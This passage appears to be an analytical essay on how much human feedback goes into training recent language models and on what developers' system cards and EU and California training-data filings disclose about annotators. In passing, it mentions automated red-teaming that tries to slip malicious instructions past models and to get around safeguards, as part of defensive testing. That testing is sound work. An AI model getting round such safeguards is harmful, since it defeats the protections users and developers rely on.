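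| R1, first checkpoint | Fine-tuning on the restyled examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, second checkpoint | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, third checkpoint | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, as released | Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 is only slightly better than R1-Zero at competition mathematics, but much better at following instructions and chatting. Much of the improvement in following instructions came from training on a few thousand restyled examples. After this training, the first checkpoint scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on the AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples.

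I would be wrong to credit human preferences with the last jump in chat quality, from 62.1 to 87.6.

AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, and R1's training reward came from DeepSeek-V3's judgments. DeepSeek took the prompt format for those judgments from Arena-Hard, another AI-judged test. R1's Arena-Hard score rose 17 points in the same stage. The scores show that training on one AI judge's ratings also raised R1's ratings from other AI judges, but users may not prefer the same answers.

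DeepSeek does not say how many annotators it used or how many answers they checked, though its author list credits two researchers with leading data labelling for the whole project. R1 used human feedback in the ordinary sense, because annotators judged the accuracy of model outputs and DeepSeek trained on what they had checked. It may not count as using human feedback by the narrowest definition, because it had no human preference labels for helpfulness.

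### Qwen3: human preferences as one reward among several

Alibaba's Qwen team describes a similar process in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), except that it kept a conventional reward model. The Qwen3 family has eight models, the largest with 235 billion parameters.

Alibaba used models for much of the work on the pretraining data. One extracted text from PDF documents, and another, Qwen2.5, cleaned it up. Qwen2.5 and two specialized models, one for mathematics and one for code, also generated trillions of tokens of textbooks, code and question-and-answer text. Alibaba then used a labelling system to classify over 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and safety. The company does not say whether it trained that system on human ratings.

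Post-training began with problems that had verified answers or tests. A chat model from the previous generation removed questions that were hard to check or that it could answer without step-by-step reasoning. QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. When it kept failing, annotators checked its answers by hand. Human review is sensible here because software may mark a correct answer wrong, possibly because the reference answer is wrong.

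To train reasoning with reinforcement learning, Alibaba used only 3,995 problems, each with an automatic check. It chose the hardest problems that the model could still learn to solve. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1. Alibaba does not say who wrote the problems.

The last stage covered more than 20 kinds of task and used three kinds of reward:

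- Rules checked things like format and whether the model had followed an instruction.
- A chat model compared answers with a reference answer where one existed.
- A reward model trained on human preference data scored answers to open-ended requests.

Alibaba used human preferences to train a reasoning model four months after R1 came out. It does not report how many preference labels it had or whether they came from paid annotators, users or public datasets.

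The six smaller Qwen3 models were trained to imitate two larger ones, Qwen3-32B and the 235-billion-parameter model. This took a tenth of the computing time of the full training process. Any human preferences in the smaller models therefore came through the larger ones. This still counts as direct use of human feedback if Alibaba collected the labels for its own models.

### DeepSeek-V4: the model as its own judge

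DeepSeek moved further from conventional RLHF in 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced the usual reward model, which needs extensive human annotation, with rubrics and a generative reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. A generative reward model is a language model that reasons in writing about an answer before scoring it.

Unusually, the model being trained also does the judging. DeepSeek applies reinforcement learning to both its judgments and its answers, so that it improves at both together. The company reports that this works better with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", because the model can extend what it learns from them to new tasks. It does not say how many annotations that is, or whether people or models wrote the rubrics.

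DeepSeek reduced human annotation but did not eliminate it. The model scores every open-ended answer in training, so a mistake in one of the few remaining annotations could affect many scores.

DeepSeek did not apply these rewards directly to the finished model. It first trained more than ten specialists, in fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, and then merged them through on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own answers, and the specialists supply the probabilities they would have given to each possible next token. Training reduces this loss:

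loss = w₁ × D(student, specialist 1) + w₂ × D(student, specialist 2) + …

D measures how far the student's probabilities are from a specialist's, and each w is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. The formula contains no labels or rewards. If annotators had taught one specialist to give shorter answers, the student would learn to do the same without training on the annotators' choices, so their influence would not be visible from this final stage alone.

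The table below compares the three recipes. "Not stated" means that the developer's report omits this information, so the recipe could have used a great deal of human work or none.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who filtered the pretraining text? | Not stated | An automatic labelling system; the source of its standards is not stated | Filters removed machine-generated pages; who designed or labelled for them is not stated |
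| Who wrote the prompts? | Authors of exams, contests and software issues; users; some software | Not stated; models filtered them | Not stated |
| Who wrote the answers? | Mostly models; annotators restyled some early examples | Models for reasoning; otherwise not stated | Not stated for fine-tuning |
| Who judged the answers? | Automatic checks, DeepSeek-V3 and annotators | Automatic checks, a chat model, a reward model fitted to human preferences, and annotators | Automatic checks and the model itself, with some human annotations |
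| How much human work? | "Thousands" of starting prompts; otherwise not stated | Not stated | "Minimal"; no count |

### Nemotron: RLHF in late 2026

NVIDIA has kept an explicit RLHF stage in its model training since Nemotron-4 340B in 2024. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists three post-training stages: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning in many task environments at once, and RLHF. NVIDIA greatly expanded the second stage for this model and still ran RLHF afterwards.

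The data for that last stage is easier to trace than Alibaba's or DeepSeek's, because NVIDIA reused it and named it in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). One part is HelpSteer3, which comes from paid annotators and succeeds the human-scored dataset behind Nemotron-4's reward model. Another is a selection of unpaid votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The rest is machine-written data about safety, although the training set's name mentions only human feedback.

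NVIDIA's judge for this stage was also a generative reward model, but NVIDIA trained it with the HelpSteer3 method, so readers can't tell from the term "generative reward model" how much a judge depends on human feedback. NVIDIA built the judge from a later version of Alibaba's Qwen3, so Alibaba's preference data may also have influenced it. The judge compared every pair of answers to a prompt. For 16 answers, that means 120 comparisons, none of which needs a new human decision.

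NVIDIA was still using RLHF by October 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher", a separate model trained mainly through RLHF to chat well and match human preferences. A judge compared each of the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and averaged its scores over several rubrics. The training mix included "newly collected preference data", which suggests that developers are not relying only on old labels. NVIDIA does not specify in that passage who supplied the new preferences.

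NVIDIA also releases more material than most companies do. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it published the reward model used for RLHF, the base model and a collection of post-training datasets. Researchers can run that reward model on their own examples and measure what kinds of responses it scores highly. They can't do this with the judges inside closed products. To trace a preference back to its source, they would still need every human label, the annotation instructions and some record of who the annotators were.

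### Which stages still use human judgments

DeepSeek claimed that reinforcement learning can remove the need for people to write out examples of reasoning, and the evidence for this is good. R1-Zero learned without any such examples, and Alibaba's largest model gained 15 points on the AIME after training on fewer than 4,000 problems whose answers could be checked automatically. R1 also popularized the idea that reasoning models no longer need human feedback, which is a broader claim than DeepSeek made.

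Most of the products built on this work still need human judgment, because a program can check whether an equation is solved correctly but not whether a condolence letter is tactful. DeepSeek acknowledged the difficulty in its R1 paper. For tasks without a reliable automatic reward, it used human annotation to create training examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

Developers have used human feedback in different ways. Alibaba trained a reward model on human preferences. NVIDIA ran RLHF on a mixture of human and synthetic data. DeepSeek had its own chat model choose between answers for R1, then had V4 grade itself with help from a few human annotations. This suggests that human preference labels are now optional, at least for a developer that already has a strong model to act as judge. The recipes don't show that a model trained with fewer human labels is just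 as good, since none of them compares a finished model with a version trained on more.

People also still do the checking. Annotators verified R1's restyled reasoning and examined the problems that QwQ-32B kept getting wrong. This work is easy to overlook because it produces no named dataset, and a developer can describe the resulting examples as model-generated. It may also be hard to automate, because developers need it most where their models fail.

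R1 has better chat scores than R1-Zero, but human involvement was only one of several differences in their training. R1 also had hundreds of thousands of extra examples, a language reward and AI-judged preferences, so the comparison does not show how much the annotators contributed.

### Paying people to write tasks

If automatic rewards replace human judges, developers need more problems that are hard, varied and checkable. Existing exams supply plenty of mathematics problems, but there is no comparable public stock of tasks such as correcting a payroll record under a company's leave policy, so someone has to invent the records, the policy and the test for success.

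*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) gives results for training on tasks of this kind. Researchers trained NVIDIA's model further with reinforcement learning on tasks that experts had built, then compared it with the model they had started from. One of their tests, AutomationBench, has 100 tool-use tasks for each of six office departments:

| Department | Pass rate before (%) | Pass rate after (%) |
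|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 10 | 33 |
| Sales | 7 | 22 |
| Operations | 24 | 37 |
| Finance | 17 | 27 |
| Marketing | 11 | 21 |
| Support | 20 | 25 |

The average pass rate rose from about 15 to 27.5 percent, though the gain on support tasks was small enough to be due to chance. Of the 600 tasks, the trained model did better on 99, worse on 23 and the same on 478. On a second test, which scores answers by the share of criteria they meet, it improved on 51 of 65 tasks. Gains on that test ranged from 8 points in medical billing to 20 in human resources.

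These are useful gains in ordinary office work, and they help explain why a developer would pay for such tasks. They don't establish that experts were necessary, because the experiment compared the trained model with the starting model, not with one trained on tasks written by a language model. The experiment began with a model NVIDIA had already built, so it isn't evidence about what went into the released version.

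Tasks like these are human data but not human feedback, because the experts who build them may never see the model's answers. A company could therefore stop buying preference labels, spend the same money on tasks, and truthfully report that it had dropped human feedback.

### How typical open-weight developers are

Three developers are too few to represent the whole market, or even every company that releases weights. Moonshot, Mistral and IBM also release weights and may make different choices. Closed developers' use of human data is more uncertain, because their circumstances differ in ways that could increase or decrease it.

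A company with a popular closed product has revenue to spend on annotators and a steady supply of user reactions. It may also be working on tasks that no available model can judge well, which makes expert help more valuable. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best closed models in reasoning by about three to six months. A developer that is behind can learn from methods and models that others have already tested, as NVIDIA did when it built a judge from Qwen3 and used Gemma's answers as a standard of comparison. However, the leading closed companies have the strongest models to use as judges, so they may have the least need for people to make routine comparisons.

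Published training recipes probably understate human work, because researchers get more credit for a clever training method than for a large order from a data vendor, and a report that stresses automation makes a model look cheap to reproduce. If a technical report doesn't say how much human work was used, that is only weak evidence that the developer paid for little of it.

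## What closed developers say in system cards and notices

Closed developers seldom publish training recipes, and they tend to mention annotators in documents written for other purposes. Anthropic and OpenAI release a system card with each major model. This is a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests, usually with a short passage on training near the front. Anthropic also has a notice explaining how it uses personal data to train Claude. Companies occasionally say more, for example when they have to explain why a release went wrong.

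These statements differ in how closely they connect human work with a particular model. They can be sorted into four grades:

- An explicit statement names a model and describes what people contributed to its training.
- A general statement describes how the company trains its models, without singling one out.
- A hint is wording that would fit human work but would also fit something else.
- Silence is a passage on training that leaves people out.

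### Users' clicks and GPT-4o

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in spring 2025 explicitly ties a reward based on users' clicks to a named release. The account is credible partly because OpenAI was admitting a mistake and had no obvious reason to invent a use of user feedback. But it covers only one update to one model, and it is explicit only about feedback from users.

Meta's paper on its social chat characters is just as explicit about paid annotators. OpenAI made its statement while explaining a failure and Meta made its statement in published research, so neither came from the documents for an ordinary release.

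Routine documents are vaguer about how developers use data from users. Anthropic says in a notice that it may train on conversations that users submit as feedback, conversations flagged for breaking its rules, and conversations from users who have opted in. The notice doesn't limit which stages of training can use these conversations, so a reader can't tell whether a user's rating becomes a reward, as it did at OpenAI, or whether the conversation just becomes more text for the model to learn from.

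Companies can also use people's conversations without using their judgments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use and had its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new final reply to each. Software, rather than users, then labelled the replies for forbidden content. OpenAI used the results to forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy.

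### Anthropic's reviewers and crowd workers

According to Anthropic's training notice, the model writes several responses to a prompt during post-training, and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Anthropic calls this a reinforcement learning feedback loop. It also fine-tunes the model on examples of appropriate answers, some specific to a field. The notice lists "feedback and ratings from people" alongside Constitutional AI, in which a model applies written principles.

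Anthropic's notice doesn't name a version of Claude or say whether the reviewers are employees or annotators hired through vendors, how many there are, or how much of the judging Anthropic has handed to models. It also omits the reward model, so a reader might think that people score every answer in training. At a minute each, reviewing the 5.3 million answers from DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would take about 88,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 44 people. A rich company could pay for that, but its training run would have to wait for the reviewers. The notice is therefore probably a simplified description of a process in which reviewers' choices train a reward model to score answers.

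Under the notice, Anthropic may also use the same training material at more than one stage and again for newer versions of its models. How long it keeps personal data depends partly on how long future versions will need it. If this applies to ratings, some of the human feedback behind a current Claude model could date from several models ago.

System cards do name a model, but the passage on training data in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, does not mention human feedback. It lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It then mentions "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" meant to make the model behave in line with Claude's constitution, the company's written account of the values it wants. The "private datasets" might include work bought from data vendors, or only licensed archives. A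 separate passage on crowd workers appears directly below.

In the passage on crowd workers, Anthropic says it partners with data work platforms whose workers improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection is another name for preference labelling, and it would probably improve a model only if Anthropic used the choices in training or in picking a version to release. Safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, might produce training data or only test results.

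The passage in the Opus 5 card refers to "our models", but this doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 5 is one of them, because Anthropic had already used the same passage in the card for the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.8. ConductAtlas, an independent service that records companies' terms and policies, captured that earlier card on July 7, 2026, and the text quoted in its *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards* matches the Opus 5 passage word for word. Anthropic's joint card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and its card for Sonnet 5 also have a "Crowd workers" section in the same position. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, evidently expects the repetition, since he heads the part on training in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) "The Usual Model Training Summary".

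The rest of the crowd-worker passage is about working conditions. Anthropic promises to work only with platforms that share its belief in fair and ethical pay and are committed to safe workplaces, and says its procurement contracts include wellness standards for crowd workers. The Opus 5 card has only two sentences on the workers, compared with 29 pages on the welfare of the model. ConductAtlas points out that the card does not specify the wellness standards or how they are audited or enforced. The contracts bind the platforms, so a worker with a complaint may have no direct claim against Anthropic.

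### OpenAI's standard sentence

OpenAI uses the same sentence about training data in its system cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 (*Update to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025) and GPT-5.6 (published on July 9, 2026). The sentence lists public information from the internet, information OpenAI gets through partners, and "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate".

Each time, the sentence explicitly names the new model, but its content is general. It begins by comparing the model with OpenAI's other models, and its claim about people is so broad that it would be true under almost any training recipe. "Information" could mean a preference label, a demonstration, a mathematics problem or a script that a staff researcher wrote. Because the sentence groups users, trainers and researchers in one clause, a reader can't work out what any of them contributed to a given model.

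In the GPT-4o episode, adding a reward based on clicks helped change how ChatGPT talked to people. A statement that users provide some of the information would have been equally accurate before and after OpenAI added the reward, so readers could not have learned of the change from it.

The phrase "human trainers" is still good evidence that OpenAI employs or hires such people and trains models on some of what they produce, because the company would have no reason to keep the phrase through several cards if nobody did that job. It does not show whether these trainers judged any of GPT-5.6's answers.

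### What GPT-6 Astra's card leaves out

By September 2026, the phrase no longer appeared where OpenAI usually put it. In its section on data and training, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only "diverse datasets" and a filtering process that, among other things, reduces personal information. OpenAI added to or corrected the card on three later dates that month, but the change log records no revision to this section.

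The phrase about human trainers is most likely missing because somebody shortened the paragraph, rather than because OpenAI stopped using them between July and September. The company cut the whole list, including public web pages and data from partners, and nobody would infer from this that it had trained Astra without the web. In a filing under EU law, OpenAI lists publicly available data, partner data and "human-generated text" for Astra, although the last term may just mean text written by people, including web pages.

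Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". The graders could be people, a reward model trained on people's choices, a language model with a rubric, or code.

The card gives more detail on adversarial testing, one of the jobs that Anthropic gives to crowd workers. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that tries to slip malicious instructions past a model. In one set of tests, OpenAI took half the prompts in each test from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, to check that Astra could also resist unfamiliar attackers. Machines now produce at least some of the attacks that OpenAI trains on, but Astra's tests also included requests from human attackers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for ways around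 its safeguards and also had human experts look for gaps.

The table sorts the statements by grade.

| Statement | Date | What it covers | What people do | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's account of the rollback | 2025 | One update to GPT-4o | Users' clicks serve as a reward | Explicit |
| Meta's paper on chat characters | 2026 | Characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger | Paid annotators compare and rewrite replies | Explicit |
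| Anthropic's training notice | Current notice | Claude models in general | Reviewers evaluate several responses to a prompt | General |
| Anthropic's passage on crowd workers | July 24, 2026 | "Our models", in the Opus 5 card | Workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack models | General |
| OpenAI's standard sentence | July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6, "like OpenAI's other models" | Users, trainers and researchers provide information | General in substance |
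| OpenAI's remark on grading | September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Someone or something grades answers | Hint |
| OpenAI's section on data and training | September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No mention | Silence |

The routine documents from Anthropic and OpenAI contain, at most, a general statement about paid annotators. The same may not be true of Google, xAI or Amazon, which write their own cards and notices and take their own legal advice.

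### How much repeated wording and silence can show

The value of a statement as evidence depends on how much likelier the company would be to make it if it were true of the model in question. Bayes' rule puts this in numbers:

odds after reading = odds before × P(wording, if annotators were used) / P(wording, if they were not)

A sentence about human trainers copied from a company's last system card is weak evidence of how the company trained its new model. A reader might start out 80 percent sure, or at odds of 4 to 1, that the company used fresh preference labels from annotators. The reader guesses that the company would have printed the sentence 98 percent of the time if it had used such labels and 90 percent of the time if it hadn't, because hardly anyone rewrites that paragraph. Seeing the sentence raises the odds to 4 × 0.98 / 0.90, or about 4.4 to 1, and the reader's confidence from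 80 to 81 percent.

Now suppose the card gives a count of the comparisons that annotators made for this model. Few companies publish such a count, so the reader puts the chance of seeing one at 20 percent if the labels exist, and at 1 percent if they don't, to allow for errors. The odds that the labels exist become 80 to 1, and the reader's confidence rises to 99 percent.

If the card has no such count, the same guesses put the chance of that omission at 80 percent if the company used annotators' labels and 99 percent if it didn't. Confidence drops only to 76 percent, because most companies that used annotators would also have omitted the count. An omission would lower confidence much more for a company that normally reports its labels. If it reported them 90 percent of the time, confidence would fall to 29 percent. These probabilities are invented, but the ordering doesn't depend on the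 exact values.

GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit this reasoning well, because OpenAI did normally mention human trainers. But the company dropped everything else in the list at the same time, so the omission is weaker evidence of a change in practice. A narrower edit would be stronger evidence. If Anthropic's next card kept safety evaluation and adversarial testing but removed preference selection, somebody would have had to delete those two words on purpose, and a change in practice would be a plausible reason.

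Five system cards with the same sentence are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, since developers may draft each card from the previous one. A sentence can therefore stay in the cards after the practice it describes has ended.

General statements are better evidence of a company's practices than of how a particular model was trained. Regulators can pursue a company over a misleading privacy notice, and staff who know the work can publicly contradict it. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Anthropic has people evaluate Claude's responses and pays for preference selection through outside platforms, and that OpenAI uses human trainers. How much this work contributed to either company's newest model is still unknown.

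### Reasons for saying little

Both companies can be precise. In the GPT-5.6 card, for example, OpenAI gives the penalty for long answers on one medical test as 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Its sentence on human trainers is less exact. The reasons can only be inferred, but several are plausible.

Trade secrecy is the most respectable reason for withholding details about annotation, since a rival could quickly copy a company's instructions to annotators. Even totals can reveal product plans. For example, a sudden order for thousands of tax problems suggests a tax product. The evidence from OpenAI on whether disclosure hurts a developer is mixed. OpenAI published detailed figures on InstructGPT's contractors in 2022 and remained a leading developer, but Meta described a similar process for Llama 2 a year later, so the openness may well have helped a competitor.

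Legal risk gives developers a reason to be vague. A worker suing over pay, or a user objecting to the use of a private conversation, could quote a precise statement about a named model in court, while a sentence about "diverse datasets" is much harder to prove false.

Concern for reputation could lead a company to mention human reviewers in one document and omit them from another. Mentioning them sounds reassuring in a notice about privacy and safety, but in an account of a model's abilities it raises questions about low pay and about how much of the skill the company bought from experts. This could explain why Anthropic describes its reviewers in the notice but leaves them out of the Opus 5 card's passage on training data. It may also be that different teams wrote the two documents and nobody compared them.

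The GPT-4o account shows why disclosure is still useful. By explaining the cause, instead of announcing only that it was fixing a problem with tone, OpenAI gave other developers and outside researchers a specific risk to look for. People who rely on a model for advice also have an interest in knowing whose preferences shaped it, and customers who care about labour conditions need to know that a workforce exists before they can ask about it.

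A developer could keep its instructions to annotators secret and still state, for each model, whether people supplied demonstrations, preference labels, rubrics or tasks, and whether it collected these for that model or reused older ones. It could also state whether the workers came through vendors, whether the quantity was closer to ten thousand items or ten million, and whether users' clicks served as a reward. Rivals would gain little from this information. The legal risk would be somewhat greater, which helps explain a company's caution but is a weaker justification for withholding the information from the public.

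## What disclosure laws have made developers say

Companies choose what to write about annotators in a system card, but two laws now require them to publish facts about their training data. The European Union's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) covers developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use. Lawmakers were thinking mainly of copyright, privacy and consumer protection. Neither law has a question about paid human work, but several developers have mentioned it in answers to broader questions.

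### The European form

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a new general-purpose model. They fill in a template from the European Commission and post the result on their websites. The Commission enforces this requirement but could not fine developers until August 2026. A fine can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

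The largest companies were slow to comply. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they had found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They suspected the companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

The dates on OpenAI's summaries fit that suspicion. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) July 30, more than seven months after it put the model on the EU market. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, about three months after that model's release. OpenAI marked both as first versions, and the Commission's power to fine began within days. For its next big model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had the summary ready the day before release. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but OpenAI seems to have responded more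 to the prospect of a fine than to the duty alone.

The template has fields for public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled web pages, user data, synthetic data, and other sources, but none for paid human work. A developer that bought preference labels from a vendor could reasonably report them as a private dataset or as an "other" source, in either case without mentioning that humans produced them.

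### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) runs to seven pages, mostly of ticked boxes and short answers.

| Field | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Provider and model | OpenAI Ireland Ltd; not a fine-tune of an earlier model; on the EU market from September 3, 2026 |
| Types and amounts of data | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, 1 million hours of audio and 1 million hours of video |
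| Public datasets | Common Crawl, and others described in general terms |
| Private datasets | Content from partners and data from other third parties; no names |
| Crawled pages | OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot; collection period from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | Yes, from OpenAI's own models and some third-party ones |
| Other sources | Data that OpenAI and its vendors create, with work by experienced professionals as the example |
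| Data processing | Measures to respect websites' opt-out signals; filters for illegal content |

The size boxes are far too coarse to show how much human data OpenAI used. For text, the top box covers everything above 10 trillion tokens. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. If each took up 1,000 tokens, including the prompt and both answers, the total would be 1.4 billion tokens, or 0.014 percent of 10 trillion. OpenAI could have ticked the same box whether it bought no comparisons or a hundred times as many as Meta collected.

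OpenAI's description beside that box includes "human-generated text" in the training mixture. This is weak evidence of paid work, because the examples that follow are web content, reference materials, technical documentation and source code.

In the template's field for private datasets, developers have to list datasets from third parties only "if publicly known". Vendors and their customers usually keep their contracts confidential, so a developer can leave out purchases that outsiders don't already know about. OpenAI answered "N/A" and added that it had worked with third parties to get data from a diverse set of domains. That description is broad enough to cover both preference labels and a database of chemical properties.

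The answers on user data are also hard to interpret. OpenAI ticked "no" for interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself and "yes" for interactions with its other products. The form doesn't distinguish between kinds of interaction, which could be the text of a conversation, a click on the thumbs-up button or a choice between two answers. The summary covers all later releases in the model's life cycle. If OpenAI added a reward based on clicks in an update, as it did with GPT-4o, readers would learn of it from this document only if the company revised it.

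OpenAI's crawling period ends in about May 2026, but the company collected some training data as late as August 6, four weeks before release. The newest material must have come from a source other than the crawler. It could have been paid work for post-training, which comes late in the process, but it could also have been user conversations or content from partners.

The clearest evidence is in the last field on sources, where OpenAI wrote that "OpenAI and our vendors create data to help our models improve". Its example is data about real knowledge work, which it created with experienced professionals. The quoted sentence is about OpenAI's models in general, but OpenAI ticked "yes" when asked whether it had used other sources to train this particular model. It described no other source that could explain that answer.

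People probably produced at least some of what the vendors contributed. The template has a separate field for synthetic data, including data that others generate on the developer's behalf, so material reported under "other sources" should include work by people. The example of the professionals supports this reading. Together, the tick and the description are good evidence that OpenAI used paid human work to train GPT-6 Astra.

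The model's system card does not mention human trainers, but the summary, dated one day earlier, also makes it very unlikely that OpenAI had stopped using them.

In the form, OpenAI gives no amount, names no vendor, and does not state what the professionals earned or at which stage it used their work. "Data representing real-world knowledge work" could mean demonstrations, rubrics, or tasks with automatic tests, like the office tasks that experts built for the experiment with Nemotron 3.5 Super. The professionals may also have compared the model's answers, but the form does not mention preference labels.

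### One answer for three models

OpenAI gave the same answer about vendors and professionals, word for word, in its summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but it changed other parts of the form. GPT-5.2's video data fell in the middle size bracket, between 10,000 and 1 million hours, while the two later models are in the top bracket. The list of models that generated synthetic data also differs in each summary. OpenAI dated the start of its crawling period to about 2018 for the two older models and to March 2013 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so the oldest pages presumably came from another party's archive.

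Since OpenAI updated those answers, it may also have checked the one about human work and found it still true, or it may have copied it. OpenAI wrote two of the three summaries within a day of each other, so the repetition shows little about change over time. In each summary, though, the company ticked "yes" for a named model, which is more specific than the stock sentence about human trainers in its system cards.

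Other companies have filled in the same template. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses the Commission's size brackets and gives July 23, 2026 as the date the model entered the EU market. Several smaller developers had published theirs by March, when Blankvoort and colleagues tested five summaries against a framework for judging their quality. They developed it with support from Mozilla and drew on quality standards from software development.

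All five passed except Microsoft's Phi. Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI initiative, got top marks throughout, and Hugging Face's SmolLM clearly met the standard. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small research teams can complete the form properly, rich companies can too.

This is a good answer to complaints about the paperwork but a weaker one to complaints about secrecy, because a team that already publishes its methods and much of its data has little left to protect. A high grade for describing data sources also doesn't guarantee much detail about annotators, since the template doesn't require it.

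### California's twelve items

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as California Civil Code section 3111. A developer must post documentation on its website before it offers Californians a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one, even if the system is free. The duty also covers systems released since January 1, 2022. The law exempts systems that only provide security or operate aircraft, and national security systems available only to federal bodies.

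Substantial modifications to a system can trigger a new filing. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a modification is substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it works, and this includes retraining and fine-tuning. A large new round of human feedback could qualify.

The statute lists twelve items for a "high-level summary" of the datasets. Most concern where the data came from, how much there is, when the developer collected and first used it, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material. None concerns annotators, their employers or their pay, but some could still reveal human work on the data. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets, which could include data vendors, and state whether they purchased or licensed the data. If a dataset has labels, they must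 describe the types of labels.

The item about labels comes closer to covering human feedback than anything in the European template. Preference labels are labels in the ordinary sense, so a developer that trains a reward model on them arguably has to mention them. The developer would not have to say whether the labels came from nurses, students or another language model.

The law also has weaker enforcement than the European one. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't assign enforcement to an agency, provide for audits or set a standard format. It would probably be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the state's attorney general can seek up to 2,500 dollars per violation. The total would depend on how a court counted violations. Private parties could sue only if the missing disclosure had cost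 them money, and they could not collect civil penalties. According to Popular AI, California's Department of Justice has asked for money to monitor and enforce the requirement, so the state does seem to intend to enforce it.

### What companies filed in California

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a single page covering all of the company's systems. It lists information from "our users or human trainers and researchers" among its sources, the same phrase OpenAI used in its system cards up to GPT-5.6, so the statute produced no new information about people's work. The summary describes text, images, audio and audiovisual content but no types of labels, a noticeable gap for a company that acknowledges using human trainers. It is up to regulators and courts to decide whether the filing complies.

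Anthropic's filing is more specific. According to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, the filing lists four types of data: text, images, "human preference data", and safety and adversarial data. It also includes "data labeling services" among Anthropic's ongoing sources of data. This is the most direct reference to human feedback in any of the filings discussed here. The filing covers Claude models in general and doesn't link the preference data to a particular version.

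There is some doubt about how Anthropic produced the document. Johnston noticed headings, colours and lists typical of files that Claude creates, and ran the text through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, which rated it 100 percent AI-generated. The title of the published file still included the word "DRAFT".

Johnston puts the chance that AI wrote the filing at about 99.99 percent because Pangram's makers claim that it wrongly flags only 1 human text in 10,000. This calculation leaves out how likely AI authorship was to begin with and how often Pangram catches AI text. If a reader had put the chance at 10 percent beforehand, and Pangram catches 90 percent of AI texts, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 1,000:1, a probability of 99.9 percent. Johnston's conclusion is still sound if the claimed error rate is right.

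Johnston also found signs that nobody had checked Anthropic's document carefully. Anthropic wrote that it trains on "billions of tokens", although Meta had used about 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. It referred readers to its system cards for the dates when it collected public data, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then its newest public model, did not include those dates. It listed four types of data but left out audio, even though Claude has a voice mode.

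These problems weaken the phrase "human preference data" as evidence. When Johnston asked Claude to write a vague filing for an imaginary AI company that followed standard practice, some of Claude's phrases were nearly identical to Anthropic's. A model asked to write such a document would probably mention preference data even without access to Anthropic's records, because most accounts of training do. On its own, the filing is weaker evidence than its legal status suggests. Anthropic's training notice and its passage on crowd workers make up for this weakness, since both independently describe people judging or choosing between the model's answers.

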